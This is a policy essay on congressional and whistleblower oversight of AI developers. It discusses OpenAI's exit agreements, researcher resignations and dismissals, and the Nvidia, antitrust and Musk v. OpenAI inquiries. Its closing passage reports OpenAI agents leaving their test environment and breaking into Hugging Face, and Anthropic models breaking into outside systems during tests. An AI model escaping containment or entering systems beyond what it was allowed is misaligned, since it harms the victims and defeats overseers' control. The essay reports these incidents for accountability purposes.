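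This rule could matter more to AI developers than its focus on securities suggests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and a company that tells investors its testing is safe while knowing otherwise may be committing fraud. An employee who knows of a dangerous test has a protected route to a federal agency with subpoena powers only if they can connect the test to a misleading statement to investors, such as one in a prospectus.

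### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would stop companies from making employees agree in advance to take retaliation claims to private arbitration. It would also give private-sector AI workers the "substantial and specific danger" standard that federal employees already have. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied that standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe. They call the bill the strongest proposal so far but want Congress to fill several gaps.

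In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed amending the annual defence bill to include nearly the same text. The amendment also covers contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower provisions.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. The defence bill was still before Congress, and it was unclear whether its final text would include the whistleblower provisions. The standalone bill had little chance of a quick vote. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the protections did not pass by 3 January, Grassley or another member of Congress would have to reintroduce them.

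### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Many of these proposals respond to a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake. When the news site Vox revealed the terms in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the terms and released former staff from their promises.

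Kokotajlo kept his shares because of the publicity. The agreements' terms helped keep them secret, and OpenAI might have gone on using them if no journalist had obtained them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, which Rule 21F-17 forbids. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

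In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let them go public if that failed.

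The letter was about the conditions for speaking and disclosed no particular danger. Some people who resigned that year were more specific. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, wrote when he left in May that the team had been "struggling for compute". The company had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, according to Lawfare. An investigator could check Leike's claim against records of how OpenAI allocated its chips. Fortune (2024) reported that by August at least ten safety researchers had left, including Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The number of departures might indicate a problem, but an investigator could not learn from it where to look.

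### What the insiders of 2026 disclosed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

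Coxon gave an informed opinion, and it cost him money, which is some evidence that he meant it. But the posts did not identify a test, document or decision that was new to the public. Hubinger's reply was closer to a disclosure, because in it a senior employee described the state of the company's own preparations. A committee could follow up by asking Anthropic for its internal assessments of how ready it was.

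Koopman (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that British MPs invited Coxon to give evidence, although the word in the headline is "called". Coxon was not among the four researchers who appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the committee his opinion that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". Koopman reported that he also said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements while at OpenAI, and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication. MPs could ask OpenAI to list the withheld papers and explain why each was withheld. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous", but acknowledged that he had left in late 2024 and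 the culture might have changed since. Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly in this industry.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, would probably be more useful to an investigator than his public statement suggests. He resigned on 3 October in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", and that AI developers should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one mistake from becoming a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

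The essay mostly gives Robinson's judgement of facts that were already public. But he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he probably knows what the drafts contained and who asked for changes. A committee that interviewed him in private could then demand the drafts from OpenAI and compare them with the published versions.

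The two unnamed employees who had warned about monitoring disclosed more than any of these better-known figures. They described the warning, who received it and the reply, and documents could confirm or refute each of these details.

### The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company denied punishing them for raising safety concerns.

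The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face incident. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of a fault in OpenAI's systems, and reported it within minutes. Koch treats the dismissals as proof that developers cannot police themselves.

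Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. Someone discussing ordinary safety work with a colleague elsewhere might reasonably use disappearing messages as a precaution, and so might someone leaking secrets. Such messages make the dispute harder to settle because they destroy the evidence. In a letter, Casar asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. A committee with subpoena power could require OpenAI to produce its investigation file.

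SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if they had deliberately passed evidence of danger to Redwood. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and Redwood is none of these. If a company relies on outside reviewers as part of its safety system, its employees need to know what they can tell those reviewers. *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the three warned their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts.

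Retaliation is difficult to prove because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a planned product and raised concerns about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Both SB 53 and the EU Directive therefore shift part of the burden of proof to the employer. Under SB 53, an employee who shows that her report contributed to her dismissal should win unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

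### What documents add

Frances Haugen's case shows how a whistleblower's documents can reveal what a company withholds. In August 2021 two US senators asked Mark Zuckerberg for Facebook's research on how its products affected young people's mental health. The company's reply included none of its own studies and said it kept such research confidential to promote "frank and open dialogue" among staff. But Haugen, a product manager who had left in May, had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*.

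In September the newspaper published a slide from a 2019 presentation stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Other documents showed that Facebook had exempted millions of prominent users from some of its normal rules. The company had told its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that this system affected only a small number of decisions. When Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, Facebook could dispute her interpretation of the research but not its existence.

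Facebook disputed Frances Haugen's interpretation and was partly right. The figure of one in three referred to girls who already had body image issues, and on most of the other problems in the survey, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Documents selected by one person can mislead, as a British committee had found in 2018 with its email about Russian internet addresses. Investigators can address this by demanding the remaining documents, which the senators could now request by name.

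Sarah Wynn-Williams had a harder time speaking. A former director of global public policy at Facebook, she had signed a severance agreement in 2017 in which she promised not to disparage the company. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused the company's leaders of misconduct and of courting the Chinese government. Meta, as Facebook is now called, took her to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court when a contract requires it. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator told her to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta. The arbitrator was enforcing the contract and did not decide whether her claims were true.

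She still testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April. Its chair, Josh Hawley, said that Meta had threatened her with damages of $50,000 for each breach of the agreement. Meta called her testimony false and said it would not interfere with her legal rights. Arbitration did stop her from publicising her book, and the sums involved might lead another former employee to decline an invitation to testify. A committee can help a willing witness in this position by issuing a subpoena, since a private contract does not excuse anyone from answering one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would keep an employee's retaliation claim out of arbitration, but it might not stop a company from bringing its own claim there over a critical book.

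### Evidence from finance

AI whistleblowing is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects, but researchers have studied whistleblowing in finance for longer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17 per cent of the cases, more than external auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent), although detecting fraud was part of the auditors' and the SEC's job.

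Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. But employees often suffered for speaking up. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

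Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde (2018) studied whether whistleblowers affect what happens after fraud is detected. They matched government records of employees' allegations with American enforcement actions for false financial reporting from 1978 to 2012. After adjusting for other features of the cases, they found that when a whistleblower was involved, companies paid roughly $90 million more in penalties, guilty executives received prison sentences about two years longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner. The researchers could not assign whistleblowers to cases at random, and employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this, but such corrections are never complete.

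The finding about detection probably transfers best to AI developers. Employees uncovered frauds because they saw records that auditors and regulators did not, and this gap in access is wider at a frontier developer, which has no equivalent of a compulsory annual audit in the United States. Researchers should not apply the fraud figures to AI, however. They can count frauds because fraud is illegal and eventually leaves investors with losses, but a dangerous test may break no law and hurt nobody, and an insider's warning that prevents an accident leaves no accident to record.

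The results on penalties depend on an agency ready to act. The SEC has prosecutors, nearly a century of case law and the power to fine. A report to California's attorney general about a poorly monitored test would go to an office that has much less experience with AI than the SEC has with securities, and that could seek only the small penalties in SB 53. No one pays a reward for exposing an AI danger unless it also involves fraud. If the health care result is a guide, Congress could get more disclosures by adding rewards to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, though it would first have to decide how to calculate them when there is no fine to share.

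### Leaks, false alarms and candour

Developers reasonably worry about leaks. Documents that prove a model is dangerous may also explain how to misuse it, and a disgruntled employee could do great harm by posting them online. This is a good reason to limit protection, in most cases, to reports made to authorities. It is a weaker reason to deny protection altogether, because a whistleblower can tell an official where a document is without copying it, and the official can then arrange to read it on the company's premises.

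Insiders can also be wrong. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about conduct he considered unethical, then went to the press. Google dismissed him, and most AI researchers rejected his claim. The episode embarrassed the company but led to no official action, which suggests that authorities can ignore a report they find unconvincing. A mistaken report would do more harm if officials could stop a model's release because of it alone, but whistleblower laws do not give them that power. The laws protect someone with a reasonable belief from retaliation and leave the authority to find out whether the belief is correct.

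The effect on candour inside companies is harder to dismiss. If engineers expect every blunt message to reach a senator, they may stop writing them, and managers may stop commissioning research that could look bad. Something like this may have happened at Meta. In September 2025, current and former researchers told Congress that after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers had steered or suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in that part of its business since 2022.

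People also stop writing things down when they see colleagues dismissed, so silencing whistleblowers would not restore candour. An internal channel that works helps more. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million employee reports to internal hotlines at American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements. The hotlines need not be the cause, because well-run companies may have busier ones. Still, the two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring went to their executives first, and the matter reached Congress only after the executives told them that testing could not wait.

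## What hearings and document demands have produced

Congress relied almost entirely on testimony when it investigated the chip company Nvidia in late 2026. A House inquiry into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in 2019 and 2020 relied on more than a million documents. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the only one of these cases that concerned a frontier developer, used both internal documents and sworn testimony.

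| Investigation | Main evidence | Time taken | What came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2026 | Sworn answers from two executives | About a month from the first request to the first published transcript | Nvidia had blocked sales to a customer suspected of smuggling and had not told the government | A preservation demand, new compliance posts and threats of more subpoenas |
| House antitrust inquiry, 2019–2020 | About 1.3 million documents | 16 months | Executives' emails about rivals they wanted to buy or undercut | Two modest laws, and lawsuits by agencies that were already investigating |
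| *Musk v. OpenAI*, 2024–2026 | Internal papers and depositions | 21 months from complaint to verdict | Sworn accounts of a disputed safety review and of the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman | Musk lost because he had sued too late |

### How Nvidia's chief executive came to testify

Nvidia designs the chips on which most frontier developers train their models, but training frontier models is not its main business, so its case shows more about how executives testify than about what a developer's logs contain. American export rules restrict sales of its best chips to China. The committees wanted to know whether chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that was a large Nvidia customer. Megaspeed is under investigation for smuggling and denies wrongdoing. US officials also say that one of its former executives, whom Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang knew,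 had contact with Chinese intelligence.

Several House Republicans first asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, for a closed-door briefing. On 10 November Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he was prepared to subpoena Huang if he did not reply by the next day, according to ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). A week later the committee announced that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had "voluntarily agreed" to transcribed interviews (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026). Mast does not appear to have issued the subpoena, so "voluntarily" is legally correct, but it omits the threat that probably produced the agreement.

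The committees questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. They put him under oath, which is unusual for a transcribed interview, and published a 253-page transcript three days later, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). The committee supplied the figure in the title and also counted 122 uses of "I don't know", which together come to about one per page.

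The count is a poor measure of evasion, because the committee did not say how many questions it asked, and a chief executive can honestly not know many things. The subjects of the questions Huang could not answer are better evidence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists facts he could not supply, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on Megaspeed and why it had stopped selling to it. The committee complained that he had had 27 days to prepare. It had announced the interview only 14 days beforehand, but that was still plenty of time to look up a sales figure.

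A witness has little reason to check the records before testifying, because an executive who hasn't read them can truthfully say he doesn't know instead of having to answer from them. *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (Ma, 2026) observes that Huang also hedged many of the answers he did give with phrases such as "to my knowledge". The committees could have reduced this problem by demanding the sales records first and asking Huang to explain them.

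### What the lawyer knew

Nvidia's Jensen Huang repeatedly told the committees that Teter, a lawyer at the company, was responsible for export compliance and checking customers. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the committees questioned Teter for nine hours the next day and that he told them much more than Huang had.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter said he ordered Megaspeed added to Nvidia's "no-sell" list after it refused to let Nvidia inspect its sites in Malaysia. Nvidia did not tell the US government. When Nvidia adds a company to the list, it also does not automatically tell the manufacturers that build its chips into servers, so a blocked company might still get the chips from one of them. Nvidia can see who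 those manufacturers' customers are. Teter also told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

Congress could act on these answers by requiring chip companies to report customers they have blocked, and investigators could follow up by asking the server manufacturers what they sold to Megaspeed afterwards. The answers are also useful because they came from the person who had made the decision. If Huang had been the only witness, the hearing would have ended with several questions he could not answer from memory.

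Teter also contradicted Huang about when Huang learned of the block on Megaspeed. Huang had testified that he learned of it "quite a bit later, in fact". Teter said he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026), which quotes both transcripts. One of them is wrong, though not necessarily lying, since they were recalling a conversation from the previous year. An email or a calendar entry could show when Huang was told.

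Such records may be incomplete. Huang testified that he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those he exchanged with President Trump. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). By then the House had been asking questions for about a month. Nvidia's lawyers may already have told staff to stop deleting records, but a committee should not have to rely on that.

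### Chip smuggling, sworn and unsworn

In 2025, while not under oath, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, he had claimed for years to be certain that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. On 1 December 2026 he told the House committees that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. When they asked several times whether he stood by his earlier statement, he talked about Nvidia's compliance procedures instead.

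Two days later, he told Scott more plainly at the Senate hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The witness may have dropped his sweeping denial because he risked prosecution for a false statement under oath. But American prosecutors had also charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips since his first statement, and his lawyers would have told him not to repeat it anywhere. A year of new evidence might have changed his position without any hearing.

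In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate under oath that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, or would divert them, to China. This claim is narrow and could be true even if Megaspeed sent every chip to China. To prove it false, an investigator would have to show what Nvidia's staff believed when they made the sales, and that Huang knew.

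### The committees' summaries against the transcript

The House committees published summaries before the transcripts, and most early press coverage relied on the summaries. One heading in the 1 December summary read "Jensen Finally Admits AI Chip Diversion Exists", but the text beneath it said only that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had seen reports and did not deny them. NPR's reading of the transcript supports the text rather than the heading. According to NPR, Huang also said that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims. The committee left this out of its summary.

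Others exaggerated the story as they repeated it. Huang did not admit that his company smuggled chips into China, but *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026), published in Futurism, said he had.

The committee corrected itself on another point, perhaps unintentionally. On 1 December it stated as fact that the former Megaspeed executive had unmonitored access to Huang's devices in China. Its later release, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), claims only that she "could have had access". Huang had said he did not believe she had such access, then described an occasion when it would have been possible.

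Mast's claim about Teter holds up better. He told reporters on 2 December that the lawyer had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, and the transcripts support him on the block of Megaspeed. But the committee's summary is unclear about when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed, mentioning both June and October 2025. The date matters because it determines how long the government went without knowing.

The summaries are still useful, mainly because the later ones give page and line numbers that let readers check them. But they argue one side, like a prosecutor's opening speech, so the transcript is a better source for journalists to quote.

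### What Nvidia and Congress did next

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. The congressional investigation deserves some of the credit for these changes, but not all of it. Nvidia was also running an internal investigation, and Huang had resigned on 23 November and then returned. On 4 December Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the internal investigation had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls and that it would file its quarterly report late. Securities law required this disclosure whether or not Congress held a hearing.

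Huang also testified that, while the board was considering his return, Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the directors that he posed no security risk. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the two House chairs called for export control legislation before the end of the year. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and one senator wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. After a month, the inquiries had led to better questions and drawn conflicting accounts from two witnesses, but had as yet produced no new law and no known charge against either witness.

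### The House antitrust inquiry

In June 2019 the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee began investigating whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were abusing their power over online markets. That September the committee's Democratic chair and senior Republican sent the companies long requests for documents, including executives' emails about particular acquisitions. The committee collected nearly 1.3 million documents, more than a million of them from Google. It does not appear to have subpoenaed the four companies, although it threatened to subpoena Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, before he agreed to testify.

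The number of documents matters less than it seems, because a company can hand over thousands that are of little use. The most damaging documents the subcommittee obtained were a few messages from early 2012, when Mark Zuckerberg was thinking about buying Instagram. Facebook's finance chief asked whether the purpose of such purchases was to neutralise a potential competitor, to acquire talent or to improve Facebook's own products. Zuckerberg answered that it was a combination of neutralising a competitor and improving Facebook's products. Less than an hour later he wrote again to say he had not meant that Facebook would buy companies to stop them competing. Readers can compare the two messages and decide which was more candid, which they could not have done if the subcommittee had only asked him about his reasons in 2020.

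The documents also improved the hearing on 29 July 2020, when the four chief executives testified by video and members could read them their own companies' emails. An Amazon lawyer had told the subcommittee under oath in 2019 that the company did not use individual sellers' data to compete with them directly, but *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that employees had done so. Bezos testified that Amazon had a policy against it but that he could not guarantee nobody had ever broken it. In 2022 the Judiciary Committee asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon had obstructed the inquiry, which Amazon denied. No charges are known to have followed.

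The subcommittee's staff published a report of about 450 pages in October 2020. It concluded that all four companies held monopoly power and recommended breaking up some of their businesses. In June 2021 the Judiciary Committee approved six bills based largely on the report's findings. Two became law in December 2022. One raised the fees that companies pay when they notify the government of large mergers, and the other made it harder for defendants to move antitrust cases brought by state attorneys general to a different court. Neither restricts how a platform treats its rivals. The four stronger bills never reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

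The federal government has since sued all four companies, but at least two of these lawsuits, which people often list among the inquiry's results, grew out of investigations that were already under way when the report came out. The Justice Department sued Google two weeks after the report, but had been investigating it since 2019. The FTC was already investigating Facebook and had its own powers to demand the emails. The Instagram messages did not win the FTC's case. In November 2025 a judge ruled for Meta, formerly Facebook, because he found that it no longer had a monopoly given competition from TikTok and YouTube.

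The inquiry's influence is easier to see in the career of Lina Khan, a lawyer who worked on the report. She became chair of the FTC in 2021, and the agency sued Amazon in 2023. President Biden might have appointed her without the inquiry, as she was already well known for an article on Amazon, but she took the job having spent more than a year studying the companies' internal documents.

### Discovery in *Musk v. OpenAI*

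A lawsuit can bring out documents that no committee has asked for. In August 2024 Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in a federal court in California. He accused them of betraying the charitable mission he had helped fund. Through discovery, each side could then demand the other's relevant papers and question its witnesses under oath.

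The papers revealed most about OpenAI's shift towards profit. In a private journal from 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and worried about being dishonest with him. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal in January 2026 when she sent the case to a jury. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted it selectively, and published longer extracts that made Brockman look more conflicted than scheming. Similar disputes had arisen over documents chosen by an opponent in the Six4Three case and in Frances Haugen's disclosures.

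More about safety came out in the depositions. In October 2025 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever answered questions for most of a day about the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He admitted that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. He also confirmed that the board had discussed a merger after firing Altman that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

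Murati's own deposition, which jurors watched on video, comes closest to what an investigator of a frontier developer would want. She testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the internal deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, the executive who apologised to Australian lawmakers in 2026, and his account did not match Altman's. Altman defended his honesty when he testified. Journalists had already reported the episode, but they relied on anonymous sources, which are easier to dismiss than a named witness under oath.

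Musk, who brought the case, also conceded under cross-examination that his own AI company, xAI, had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own, which OpenAI forbids. No regulator appears to have asked him about this.

None of this changed the result. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge, who was not bound by the finding, accepted it the same day. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. Musk said he would appeal.

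Lawsuits like Musk's have serious defects as a method of oversight. The disputed safety review took place in 2023, and OpenAI had replaced the model several times by the time jurors heard about it. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence that would help a claim about charity, so they had little reason to collect test results or incident logs. Most of what the parties exchanged stayed confidential, and a settlement might have kept the rest from the public. Few people can afford such a case, and those who can are likely to have interests of their own, as Musk did.

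Discovery can also reach critics. OpenAI used the case to subpoena several non-profits that had opposed its restructuring, and asked some of them about their funders and private communications. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. The groups called the subpoenas intimidation. The legal bill alone may discourage an organisation with only a handful of staff.

Still, because of the lawsuit, a committee can now demand Sutskever's memo and the safety board's records of that review by name, instead of asking OpenAI whether it has ever had a disagreement about safety.

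### What researchers have measured

Most research on legislative inquiries asks whether they change government, which is easier to measure than whether they change companies.

The most careful British study is *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton. They tracked the recommendations of seven House of Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010, and interviewed dozens of MPs, officials and others. The government accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations and carried out a similar share. Ambitious recommendations were less likely to succeed, but roughly a third of those calling for a significant policy change did.

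These figures could overstate or understate committees' influence. A committee can appear influential by recommending something a minister already plans to do. Interviewees also described officials changing a policy in advance because they imagined having to defend it to a committee, which a count of recommendations cannot capture. Something similar may happen in a company's legal department, but nobody has measured it at a frontier developer.

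In *Investigating the President* (2016), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler catalogued investigative hearings in the US Congress from 1898 to 2014. For the years with regular opinion polls, they estimated that 20 extra days of hearings in a month cut a president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points, after adjusting for the economy, wars and other influences. They argue that presidents change course partly to avoid this damage. Company chief executives, by contrast, do not stand for election, and a fall in popularity may hardly affect a company with eager investors.

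Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) offers more direct evidence on whether hearings change conduct. It compares reported failings at federal agencies that were the subject of a hearing with similar failings that were not, and finds that failings were less likely to recur after a hearing. Congress may choose to hold hearings on failings that are easier to fix, which would exaggerate the effect. It also controls the agencies' budgets, which gives it leverage over them that it lacks over OpenAI.

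The evidence on companies is mostly anecdotal. In November 2012 the Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned Starbucks, Google and Amazon about how little British tax they paid. The next month Starbucks promised to pay about £20 million over two years, which it said it did not owe. But Reuters had already published the story, and customers were calling for a boycott. The hearing added to that pressure, though it is impossible to say how much.

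### Why famous inquiries are a poor sample

People who defend legislative inquiries tend to cite Watergate or the tobacco hearings, not the inquiries that held a session and published nothing. Inquiries usually become famous because they found something, so judging them by the famous cases overstates how well they work.

*Divided We Govern* (1991), by the political scientist David Mayhew, examined whether Congress investigates more when the president's opponents control it, and found little difference. Mayhew counted major congressional investigations since 1946 that had reached the front page of *The New York Times* on at least 20 days. That list suited his question, but it cannot show how often investigations fail, because it was selected for publicity. Measuring that would require listing every inquiry opened in a given period, including those that committees quietly abandoned, and recording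 what each one obtained.

The cases discussed here are skewed toward famous companies and people. Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies, four famous chief executives testified in the antitrust inquiry, and two of the best-known men in technology faced each other in *Musk v. OpenAI*. The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI, which has led to no announced result, is probably more typical.

A later law or lawsuit does not prove that a hearing mattered. The same scandal often causes both the hearing and the law, so the law might have passed anyway. The best evidence that an inquiry mattered is usually smaller and more specific, such as a document that nobody else had or an official who changed a decision after reading it. Teter's testimony about the no-sell list may prove to be an example if Congress requires chip companies to report the customers they block.

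### Theatre and evasive answers

There is a strong case that hearings are mostly theatre. Each member gets a few minutes, and many use them for a speech. Ju Yeon Park (2023) analysed transcripts of House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016 and found that members who grandstanded more tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election. Members therefore have a reason to perform even if they learn nothing. At the Nvidia hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" before he had answered any questions. Closed questioning does not prevent this behaviour. Two days earlier, a House questioner had asked Huang behind closed doors whether he had a memory disorder.

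Even evasive testimony has proved useful. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies swore to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, leaked papers from one of the companies became public, including a 1963 memo in which its lawyer had called nicotine an addictive drug. The sworn denials made the papers far more damaging, because the companies could no longer say they had always been frank about the risk.

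The tobacco case also shows the limits of hearings. The Justice Department investigated whether the executives had committed perjury but never charged them with it, partly because it is hard to disprove a statement about what someone believes. In a 1998 settlement, the industry agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion to end lawsuits in which the states had obtained the companies' own documents.

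So an evasive answer under oath can be useful, but only if someone follows it up. It commits the witness to a version of events and may point to someone who knows more, as Huang's answers pointed to Teter. If nobody questions that person or obtains the documents, the committee has only a transcript full of "I do not recall". An executive of a frontier developer, asked who had approved a test without safeguards, could give the same answer at no legal risk if it were true. Companies can make it true by keeping such decisions several levels below the people who testify.

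The concern here is the order of the work more than whether to hold hearings. The antitrust subcommittee collected documents for months and questioned the chief executives near the end. In the Nvidia inquiry, the House questioned Huang first and his lawyer second, and a Senate chair did not demand that the company keep its records until the third day. The new committees in January could still fix this by requesting the messages, meeting notes and no-sell entries from 2025, unless Huang, who habitually deletes messages, has already deleted the ones that matter.

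## What an investigation of a frontier developer would have to obtain

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good example because legislators have put their questions about it in writing, and OpenAI and outside researchers have published enough to show which records exist. An inquiry into why OpenAI's agents left their test environment could get most of those records using powers American authorities already have, but it would have much more trouble getting new tests of the model that did most of the damage.

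### The letters of August 2026

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, and asked it to publish the logs of the incident. Casar's office released the letter the same day (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). It also released a letter asking Anthropic 17 questions about three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Both companies had until 24 August to answer, but neither was legally required to.

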